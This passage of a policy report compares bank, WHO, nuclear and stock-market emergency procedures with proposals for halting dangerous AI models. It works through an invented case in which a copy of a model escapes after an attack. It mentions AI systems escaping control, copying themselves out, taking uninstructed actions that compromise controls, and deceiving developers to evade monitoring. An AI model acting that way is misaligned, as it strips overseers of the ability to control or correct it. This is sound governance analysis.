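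However, the Act is mainly meant for supervision and fits the Friday case badly. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into use. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was a research model under test, so its developer could argue that the Commission's powers did not apply. Withdrawing a model from sale also would not stop an escaped copy.

### What would count as an emergency

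Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches without specifying who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar complaint about California's and Congress's November proposals, which assume that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe. If the power is undefined, an official might use it against a company that had only annoyed the government, while an honest official might be too worried about a lawsuit to use it at all.

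The objection that an AI trigger would be vague is fair, but the bank law's trigger is vague too. Nobody can measure in advance whether losses for depositors would have "serious adverse effects" on the economy. Congress dealt with this by requiring several people to agree, so a Treasury Secretary who wanted to help a friend's bank would first have to persuade two boards. A vague AI trigger might be acceptable on similar terms, but it would be much more dangerous if one official could act on it alone.

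The bank regulators had another advantage in 2023, because they applied the vague test to two banks that had already visibly failed. The nearest equivalent for AI may be the "control incident", a term from voluntary guidance that three US agencies published the day after the Super Intelligence Force's first meeting. According to Hoefer, a control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises its operator's controls. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. That would settle the argument over whether an incident that begins in a test is real enough to report.

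This definition, though, is both too broad and too narrow to serve as a trigger for shutdowns. The visa applications would probably qualify, but they would not justify switching off a widely used model. The definition also leaves out cases in which an adversary directs the model's actions, so it would miss two of Wasil and colleagues' three scenarios: the theft of a model by a foreign state and the use of a public model to develop a biological weapon.

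Anthropic has reportedly suggested a much higher threshold. Its draft bill would limit government action against advanced models to imminent and catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Critics said the bill would let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. The draft would protect developers from orders based on a hunch, but in the Friday night scenario, officials know a copy of a model has escaped and have no evidence that it has hurt anyone. If they must wait until catastrophe is imminent, the copy may be much harder to stop.

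The two thresholds could authorize different actions. A control incident, or credible evidence of theft or serious misuse, could be enough to convene the authority and let it demand logs or have machines isolated. An order to shut down a model that millions of people use could require stronger evidence and agreement from more people. The authority would then have options between doing nothing and shutting down a hospital's software.

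### How the bank rules and the AI proposals compare

The bank law specifies whose votes count. The Kill Switch Act would at least name a department, while California's proposal, in Newsroom America's account, would give the power to "the state". Under the bank procedure, the FDIC also takes control of the failing bank and can replace its managers, including the chief executive. An AI authority could not easily do the same, because removing the people who understood the model might leave no one able to read the logs. It would need its own technical staff before it could safely exclude the developer's chief executive from its deliberations.

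The two-thirds rule gives dissenters some power. On a five-member board such as the FDIC's, two members who think a rescue is a mistake can block it, so the others have a reason to listen. If a single department could order a shutdown, an official with doubts could not block it unless the law provided for that. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that outside groups should be able to publicise or appeal the rejection of their advice, but that proposal concerns safety standards, where there is time for an appeal.

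The bank law also requires the boards to make their recommendations in writing, and the Treasury to document its decision and notify Congress. In their voluntary guidance on AI, the agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and to reconstruct what their agents did. Those records cover the model's behaviour, so an authority would need a separate record of what its own members knew when they gave an order.

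Expiry was simpler in the bank cases, because each decision covered one bank and officials had to repeat the procedure to protect another bank's depositors. A restriction on an AI model has no such limit. The Super Intelligence Force's 120-day deadline applies to policy work and would not end a restriction. The British proposal would confine its powers to a crisis, but somebody would still have to declare the crisis over unless the law included a sunset clause, which would end the powers on a fixed date if nobody renewed them.

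The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, must review each use of the bank exception. CNAS similarly wants a permanent mechanism for learning from AI incidents. Auditors of a bank rescue can get most of what they need from government files, but reviewers of an AI emergency would also need the developer's files. If the authority's power to demand information ended with the crisis, reviewers would depend on the company to share its logs voluntarily.

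## The case for letting AI developers decide first

Even an authority with every power in the California proposal would have to start by calling the developer, because the developer has the logs, the engineers and the ability to shut the model down. Supporters of letting developers decide first want the company to stop the model as soon as its staff are worried and to tell the government at the same time. Officials could then focus on the servers that the company cannot reach.

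The obvious advantage of letting developers decide first is speed. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a system that tracks every job the company's research models are running and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, the models stop. Ministers in COBR, by contrast, would be reading a summary about two hours old.

A company also doesn't need permission to switch off its own machines. Officials who order a halt may have to defend the order in court, so they need evidence. An engineer can stop a training run on a hunch, and if the hunch is wrong, the company loses some computing time.

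In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training on fairly thin evidence. It had preliminary signs that Astra, a then unreleased model, might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability, and it had just been through the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Staff then reviewed the suspended jobs one at a time to decide which could safely restart, which an outside official would have struggled to do.

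The developer's record at noticing trouble is much weaker. OpenAI admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In August it also said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September it disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Even an alarm may not be enough. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an alert that failed to produce the expected stop among OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures.

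A developer is well placed to see a problem first, but only if it is monitoring its systems. The case for letting it decide first is strongest for quick, reversible steps on its own machines, and weak once a copy of the model is running on someone else's.

### Who can stop a model inside a company

OpenAI's on-call staff can stop an activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who have the 30 minutes described earlier to show that the alarm is false. Larger decisions go through the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

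That board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, can also delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI (2025)). It is less clear whether it could halt training in the middle of the night. The roles may change, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It is also disputed who would do the work, since the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

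OpenAI summarises its separate incident response plan in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. Staff use the plan to decide whether an event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to tell. The public summary omits the severity levels and does not name anyone with the power to order a halt. Review is optional, since OpenAI "may" hold a retrospective if it needs one. Fried and Sabin report that employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if a colleague overrules them, but this is not much help if senior leadership made the decision.

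Anthropic calls its equivalent the Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3.3 took effect in May 2026. Since April the policy has stated that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, even if the policy does not require one, but this does not oblige anyone to order a pause. An earlier version created a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy, and committed the company to having internal procedures for incidents.

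Anthropic's main outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company and the right to choose a majority of its board. The trustees get regular briefings, and since April they have been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve its choice of reviewers. These powers don't let them stop a model themselves, but the directors they choose could replace the chief executive.

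Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company can release a model that reaches a specified level of dangerous ability only after a governance body accepts a written argument that the model is safe enough. The company also "aims to" inform governments if such a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not reduced, but this wording leaves it a lot of discretion.

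In July 2025, researchers at RAND, a US research institute, found that companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, 2025). They advised developers to write down how staff should escalate an incident and to practise doing it. They also wanted governments to consider compulsory reporting, and to give worried employees a protected way to contact the government.

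OpenAI has since filled part of the gap. Its 30-minute rule is a real threshold, but it covers one activity at one company and does not settle when someone should wake the chief executive or call the government. The Frontier Governance Framework sorts loss-of-control risk into three tiers according to what a model can do, such as whether it can reliably evade monitoring. Those tiers may help a developer decide whether to release the model, but they would not help an engineer judge whether the strange traffic on the screen is an emergency.

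OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) contains a more promising proposal, which is to require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Stopping would then be the default, and whoever wanted to continue would have to make the case for it. OpenAI was still writing the framework for this when it published the guidelines.

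### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board provides the best-known case of a few people at an AI company using an emergency power, though the case did not involve a dangerous model. The board controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission that AI should benefit humanity, rather than to investors. Three members left during 2023 and nobody replaced them, which left six, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the chair. The other four could outvote those two only if all four agreed.

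On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman, removed Brockman as chair and announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company, learned of the decision shortly before the public. Brockman resigned that day.

The four OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in November 2023 kept their plan secret because, as one of them, Helen Toner, later explained, they expected him to do everything possible to block it. Their fear was reasonable, but because of the secrecy they had not won over the senior staff or the main investor, and had no fuller explanation ready when employees asked what Altman had been dishonest about. Over the weekend after the firing, they gave no public examples of his dishonesty. On Sunday night they appointed a second interim chief executive.

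By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. Those employees included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the company announced an agreement for Altman to return. Only one of the four directors, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the new board.

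The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal. They attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. They also noted that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned the main people affected, held a full inquiry or let Altman respond.

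Dismissing a chief executive is different from switching off a model, and nothing forced these directors to act that Friday. The case still matters because their legal power was not in doubt, yet they could not make their decision last five days. Employees and an investor had no vote, but the company could not run without them. Directors who halted a profitable model might meet the same resistance, especially if their evidence was secret. They would at least need an explanation ready before they gave the order, and some of the people carrying it out would have to know the reason.

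The full review has never been published by anyone, and this limits what other boards can learn from it.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI developers made several discoveries that could eventually weaken encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. These events unfolded more slowly than the Friday case, but they show how companies and a government share a decision when neither has a procedure for it.

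On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected systems in use.

Later findings by AI developers stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, that they were advancing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause.

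The NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that Anthropic had been holding off since October, Google had almost stopped in November, and OpenAI had paused too, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied.

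On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

Formally, the companies decided. The reports describe a request, and none identifies a law that would have compelled a company to agree. In practice, it is hard for a company to refuse an intelligence agency when the government can cause it problems in other ways. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime, and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. It was also unclear whether anyone had ordered the June restrictions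 on Anthropic's models.

The request became known through leaks weeks after the NSA made it, and the reports give no date for the pause to end. If the pause turns out to have been a mistake, a reviewer will have trouble finding out from the public record who should have lifted it.

The case supports letting developers decide first in one respect. The companies found the problem, understood it and told the government before anybody suffered harm, and the NSA then warned the public to upgrade its encryption. VandeHei considers this smart and proactive. But at least two companies made such discoveries independently, so a third could too, perhaps in another country. A developer that pauses alone can contain its own model, but it cannot stop others from discovering the same mathematics.

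By 7 December the NSA was considering formal rules, including security clearances for people doing sensitive work and a first look for the agency at significant findings, according to Reuters' sources. Written rules would at least make it clear who was deciding.

### When developers must report an incident

If developers decide first, they need to tell the government soon afterwards. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

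The deadlines look rather long beside the invented Friday case, which begins at six in the evening.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Latest time in the Friday case |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A Saturday 15 days later, if the incident counts at all |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Monday evening, as the example ends |
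| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious security breach, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious harm | Wednesday, if the incident is a security breach |

California's definition of a critical incident may matter more than its reporting deadline. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls also counts, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. On Friday night the developer knows only that a copy exists, so it could reasonably conclude that it owes California no report. The 24-hour rule would still apply if the copy qualified as a critical incident and put lives at imminent risk.

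The European code fits better because it expressly covers the theft of a model's weights and a model copying itself out. It also calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The updates and report would be more useful to a later review than to anyone on the Friday call.

OpenAI's targets are no faster. It aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within twelve, and it allows longer for complex cases that involve other companies. The 72-hour example includes only one business day. These targets are for telling the public, though, and OpenAI could call officials much earlier.

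All these deadlines start only when the company knows enough to recognise the incident. OpenAI's staff did not connect their models with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, so even a one-hour deadline would have changed little before then. An emergency body also needs a rule under which a developer makes a short call when it suspects an incident and sends the full report later. The developer would need some protection if the suspicion proved wrong, or its lawyers would advise it to wait.

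### The conflict of interest

The company that sees the evidence first also stands to lose money by acting on it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026 while assuring governments that their models were safe. A developer that restricted a model unnecessarily would lose customers, while much of the harm from leaving a dangerous model running would fall on other people.

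The companies can reply that OpenAI did pause in August, at considerable cost. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if models' abilities outpaced safety work. But according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in the same few days that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Perhaps both were right, since their models and safeguards differed. But each company was judging its own case, and outsiders had no good way to check.

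Reporting duties help with this because they make it riskier to stay silent. A manager tempted to delay a report has to consider that an employee may tell the state, and SB 53 protects employees who report certain serious dangers. The duty works less well when a company sincerely but wrongly believes its model is harmless, because it will not think it has anything to report.

Outside directors can question that belief if they hear about the problem in time. OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's trustees are suited to reviewing a release or a risk report over several weeks. In an emergency, they would need a number to call, direct access to the engineers, and a quorum small enough to assemble quickly outside working hours. They would also need support inside the company, which OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit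 Trust* similarly doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice, although the commenter argued that Anthropic's board could lawfully dismiss the chief executive for the public good at great cost to shareholders.

A developer's conflict of interest affects some decisions more than others. A developer has little reason to halt its own model without cause, so there is little risk in letting it do so immediately and on weak evidence. The temptation is to keep a model running, restart it too soon or tell nobody, so those decisions should require the agreement of someone who does not profit from them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to impose safety and security requirements on companies like OpenAI, but OpenAI would still have to accept an outsider's refusal when the model was its own.

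## The case for an international emergency committee

Most countries have no frontier developer, yet their governments would have to deal with the consequences if a developer decided to restart a dangerous model. In the invented example, the government of the country with the second group of machines might first learn about the escaped copy from a journalist.

Supporters of an international committee want every government to know whom to call about an AI emergency, and they want someone to be responsible for warning the others. Their strongest argument is that rival governments might trust a group of experts from many countries more than the developer's home government. The home government has commercial and military reasons to play down an incident, and its rivals may suspect a trick if it asks them to switch off machines on their own territory. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's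 health agency, has used such a group since 2009.

### How the WHO committee works

The WHO convenes an Emergency Committee when an outbreak may be a "public health emergency of international concern". WHO's *Emergencies* defines such an emergency as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Because the definition is based on risk, an AI version could cover an escaped model before it had hurt anyone.

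The committee works under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country. The WHO's Director-General appoints a roster of experts, including one at each country's request, according to WHO's *IHR Expert Roster*. For each outbreak, the Director-General picks committee members, mostly from this roster, for their expertise and with some regard to geography. At least one member should be nominated by the country with the outbreak.

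The Covid committee had 18 members and 12 advisers (Dolea, 2023, *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*). The WHO checks members and advisers for conflicts of interest at every meeting. This would be harder for an AI committee, because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that make them or own shares in those companies.

The committee elects its own chair and gives its views, but the Director-General decides. The Director-General must first consult the affected country. If they cannot agree within 48 hours on whether there is an emergency, the question goes to the committee. The country can put its case to the committee but cannot have the meeting postponed. By July 2023, the WHO had convened committees on ten events and declared emergencies over seven of them.

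Under the same rule, a reluctant government in the Friday case could delay a ruling until Sunday evening. The procedure can be faster when nobody objects. In August 2024, the committee on mpox (formerly monkeypox) held its first meeting and the Director-General declared an emergency on the same day, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*. The recommendations followed five days later.

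These temporary recommendations give countries non-binding advice on measures such as screening travellers. They expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, for up to three months at a time. During the 2024 mpox emergency, the Director-General issued a new set roughly every three months until the emergency ended in September 2025.

Temporary recommendations also may not continue beyond the second annual meeting that the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, holds after the declaration. This limit has been less effective, because the Assembly endorsed going past it for both polio and Covid. The declaration itself has no expiry date. The polio emergency began in May 2014 and was still in effect when its committee held its 35th meeting in May 2023.

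### The divided committees of 2020 and 2022

On 22 January 2020, the committee met by teleconference to discuss a new coronavirus in China and could not agree. China then announced new containment measures in Wuhan, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, reconvened the committee the next day. By then China had confirmed 557 cases and 17 deaths.

The members still disagreed. The chair, Didier Houssin, said that half of them favoured declaring an emergency, according to Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020). The official statement from WHO (2020) gives no count but reports that several members thought it too early to declare, partly because the only choice was between a full emergency and none. It also includes a request for an intermediate level of alert. Tedros accepted the advice not to declare. The committee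 met again on 30 January and agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, and Tedros declared one.

The disagreement therefore cost a week, which is more than twice the length of the whole Friday case.

When the committee first discussed mpox on 23 June 2022, 11 members opposed declaring an emergency and three favoured it, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus followed the majority. The WHO then knew of about 3,000 cases in 47 countries. A month later it knew of more than 16,000 in 75 countries. The committee met again on 21 July and still opposed a declaration, nine to six. Tedros declared an emergency anyway on 23 July, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's recommendation.

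In the press conference transcript from WHO (2022), Tedros described himself as a tie-breaker, but there was no tie, and he sided with the minority of six. He gave a better explanation when he said that the count was not a vote, because the committee advises and he was responsible for deciding. If the majority had been able to bind him, WHO would not have declared an emergency that July.

The opponents had serious reasons, which WHO (2022) published in the report of the meeting. They argued that the WHO's assessment of the global risk had not changed since June, that cases seemed to be levelling off in some countries, and that a declaration could increase the stigma against gay and bisexual men, who made up most of the patients. Supporters replied that the outbreak met all three criteria in the Regulations and that cases were still rising overall. It is hard to say who was right, since nobody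 knows how the outbreak would have gone without the declaration.

### What changed in 2025

Amendments to the Regulations that came into force in September 2025 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", rather than the intermediate one the committee had wanted in 2020. The new level applies to a disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and seriously disrupting society, or is at high risk of doing so. Dolea answers the complaint about the all-or-nothing choice by saying that convening the committee already alerts the world. An AI body could also warn people simply by announcing a meeting before it had reached a conclusion.

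The full text is in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). Several changes concern openness. The Director-General must now send countries the evidence behind any recommendations and tell them who sat on the committee, as well as its views. If a country refuses the WHO's help in assessing an outbreak and the risk is great enough, the WHO "should" (previously "may") tell other countries what it knows.

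The recommendations are still not binding. WHO (2023) noted proposals during the negotiations to delete "non-binding" from their definition, but the adopted amendments keep the word.

### The nuclear convention of 1986

Governments can also agree on a duty to warn each other without setting up a committee. On 28 April 1986, monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl. The Soviet Union admitted the accident that evening, more than two days after the explosion. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

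The convention applies when an accident may send a significant amount of radiation across a border. The country responsible must immediately tell the countries the accident may affect what happened, when and where, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each member country must also have a contact point available at all times.

An AI version of this duty to notify would have settled one of Saturday's questions in the invented example, because officials would have had to tell the other government about the machines in its country as soon as they knew of them. But it would help only once the developer's government knew. It would also be harder to catch a country that stayed silent about an AI incident than one that stayed silent about a radiation leak. Swedish scientists could work out from the wind and the fallout where the radiation had come from, but Hugging Face,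 which detected its intruder, could not tell whose model it was.

### Proposals for AI

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the British think tank Chatham House, that binding international agreement on AI is close to impossible for now but a crisis could briefly make it possible. They therefore want governments to draft agreements in advance. Diplomats would settle the scope, main duties and wording, and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement, until governments were ready to sign. The drafts would have separable parts so governments could use whichever fitted the crisis.

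The cited precedent is a draft amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The United States led the drafting of limits on a group of refrigerant gases, and the text was ready years before countries agreed to it in 2016.

Some of the proposals would not need a treaty. The UN's technology office could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders, and governments could agree on "red lines" that would trigger them. The national AI safety institutes, which already test models together, could form rapid-response teams to diagnose an incident and advise on containing it. The report suggests starting with allies that already share intelligence.

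A team of allies could probably work quickly, but it would leave out China and most of the countries that host no developer. Also, if governments will sign only after a disaster, the drafts will mainly help with the next disaster. The nuclear convention has this weakness as a precedent because it came after Chernobyl.

Others want a coordinator based at the UN, because its membership is much wider than any alliance's and its backing would give extraordinary measures more legitimacy. Each government would name an official whom the coordinator could reach at any hour, and they would all practise together. Wilkinson and colleagues are less hopeful about the UN, because they think its search for consensus weakens agreements and that open talks among so many countries would be too slow in an emergency.

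The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, has called for an AI emergency playbook that borrows from existing crisis plans. It separates failures of safety or reliability, breaches of security or privacy, and malicious use, since each needs a different response. These categories would help a coordinator decide whom to call. But in the Friday case, nobody knows at first whether the model escaped or a thief took it, so the coordinator would have to call two sets of people.

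The UK's proposal has the most political backing but the least detail. The UK wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the UK's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. The UK has also offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which would help governments that have no one able to read a model's logs.

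### Whether powerful countries would take part

One objection is that the countries with the most capable models will not let an international body make decisions about them. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the United States sees no reason to limit its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. The WHO's recent history supports the objection. The United States rejected the amended Regulations in July 2025 and left the organisation in January 2026.

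Supporters can reply that the WHO committee has never given anyone orders. A body that only declares an emergency and recommends a response would leave decisions to the US and Chinese governments. It also would not need a copy of anyone's model, so China's objection to inspections would not apply.

But countries can ignore a recommendation. On 30 January 2020, the WHO advised against travel restrictions, and the next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Many other countries imposed restrictions too. Devex's *How should the world be warned of global health emergencies* reports that, later that year, the chair of a committee reviewing the Regulations said countries' incentives to follow travel recommendations needed further study. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the Covid response as a failure that should not be repeated, partly because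 the WHO had no means of enforcement.

A declaration can still have practical effects. Under the Regulations, the WHO normally keeps a country's outbreak reports confidential from other countries, but may share them once it declares an emergency. An AI body could promise governments the same confidentiality to encourage them to report early. Countries could also write the declaration into their own laws, for example by requiring hosting companies to isolate any machines the body identifies. The government of the country with the second group of machines would then be following its own law rather than an American request.

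An international emergency committee would be most useful in countries where a stolen or escaped model might end up. It would have much less influence over the country where the developer is based, which is the only one that could reliably order the developer to stop.

### What the proposals leave out

The WHO has an answer, if an imperfect one, to each of the five design questions. The AI proposals leave most of them open.

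| | Membership | Dissent | Records | Expiry | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO committee | Experts advise, Director-General decides | Report gives both sides without names | Published report of each meeting | Three months for recommendations, none for the declaration | Review committee set up by the Director-General |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Experts from safety institutes, no rule on who decides | No rule | Shared incident data, but no record of decisions | No date | Audit by the institutes' network or a UN panel |
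| UN coordinator | National contacts, no rule on who decides | No rule | Standard incident reports | No date | No named reviewer |
| Manchester Compact | No emergency body | No rule | Incident reports from developers | No date | Outside checks on developers, not on governments |

None of the AI proposals has an equivalent of the Director-General, which is a serious gap. When the experts disagreed in July 2022, someone still had to decide, and the Director-General could do so with some authority because the WHO's member countries had elected him. An AI body made up only of technical experts might split nine to six and have no way to act.

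The WHO's treatment of dissent has improved since 2020. Its January 2020 statement gives one reason for waiting and none for declaring an emergency, whereas its July 2022 report sets out both sides at length. Between the two, a review committee recommended that members not be required to reach a consensus and that reports include their disagreements. Leaving members' names out of these accounts may help experts disagree with their own governments. On an AI committee, it would also make conflicts of interest harder for readers to notice, for example if everyone who opposed restricting a model had once worked for its developer.

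The WHO's arrangements for review are weaker because the Director-General sets up the committee that examines how the Regulations worked, including the Director-General's own part. Reviewers of an AI emergency would have no right to see the logs if the developer's home country had not joined the body.

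## The case for fixing the response in advance

The WHO's experts lost a week to disagreement in January 2020, and even COBR would struggle to keep up with an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face. Supporters of fixing the response in advance conclude that no committee can make the first decision quickly enough in a fast AI emergency. They want people to make that decision months earlier, as either an automatic rule or a written order that only needs a signature.

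Fixing the response in advance saves time and allows wider consultation. People drafting a rule before a crisis can consult engineers, lawyers and hospitals, while officials deciding during one can consult only the people they can reach at short notice. An automatic rule also helps with the developer's conflict of interest, because no manager then has to decide whether to act on a worrying log when doing so could lose the company money.

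Stock markets adopted preset responses after October 1987, when US share prices fell by nearly 23% in a day and the rush to sell overwhelmed the exchanges. A presidential task force argued for planned trading halts because the alternative was "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

### Stock-market circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall by a set amount. The US version measures the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 pm halts trading for 15 minutes, according to the regulator's guide, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day.

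The 7% breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as Covid spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges with advice from large trading firms, describes what happened.

| Date | Start of halt | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | Prices recovered slightly, then closed 7.6% down |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | Prices recovered slightly, then closed 9.5% down |
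| 16 March | 9:30 am, one second after opening | Prices closed 12% down |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | Prices fell to 9.8% down, then closed 5.2% down |

Computers checked the index every second, and trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped promptly. Staff at the Chicago exchange that trades futures (contracts on the index's later value) had to halt trading manually. They learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime. An AI circuit breaker would leave a similar gap if one hosting company's machines stopped automatically while another company waited for a phone call.

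The circuit breakers reliably stopped trading, but it is less certain that they calmed traders. The MWCB Working Group thought they had, but its members ran the breakers or traded on the markets that used them. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made the rules permanent in 2022, it found the evidence of calming inconclusive, though the halts had done no apparent harm (SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022)). The study *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that buyers returned to the shares that had fallen furthest.

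A circuit breaker can even make a trading halt more likely. The economists Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing modelled this "magnet effect" in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). MIT Sloan explains that investors don't want to be stuck with their shares during a halt, so prices become more volatile near the threshold and are more likely to reach it. China may have seen this in January 2016. Its new breakers paused trading at 5% and closed the market at 7%. They closed the market on two of their first four days, and regulators then suspended them. The MWCB Working Group found no such effect at the American thresholds of 7% and 13%.

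People could react to an AI breaker too. A developer that expected a halt might hurry to finish a training run, or avoid recording the event that would trigger the halt. An attacker might trip the breaker to take the hospitals' software offline.

### Setting the threshold

The United States has repeatedly changed its threshold for halting stock trading. The 1988 rules used a fixed number of points on the Dow Jones index, and the first trigger was then equal to a fall of about 12%. By October 1997 share prices had risen so much that even a higher number of points amounted to a fall of only 4.5%. Trading halted, prices kept falling after it resumed, and a further trigger closed the market for the day at a loss of about 7%. Most people afterwards thought the closure unnecessary, and the exchanges raised the lowest threshold to 10%. They lowered it to 7% after May 2010, when the market fell about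 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt.

An AI trigger such as a fixed number of servers could go out of date in the same way, and probably much faster. It would also be harder to choose than a stock market trigger. The MWCB Working Group could count the days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 had fallen by 7% at some point (there were 16), but AI has only a short record of incidents and no single number that everyone accepts as a measure of danger.

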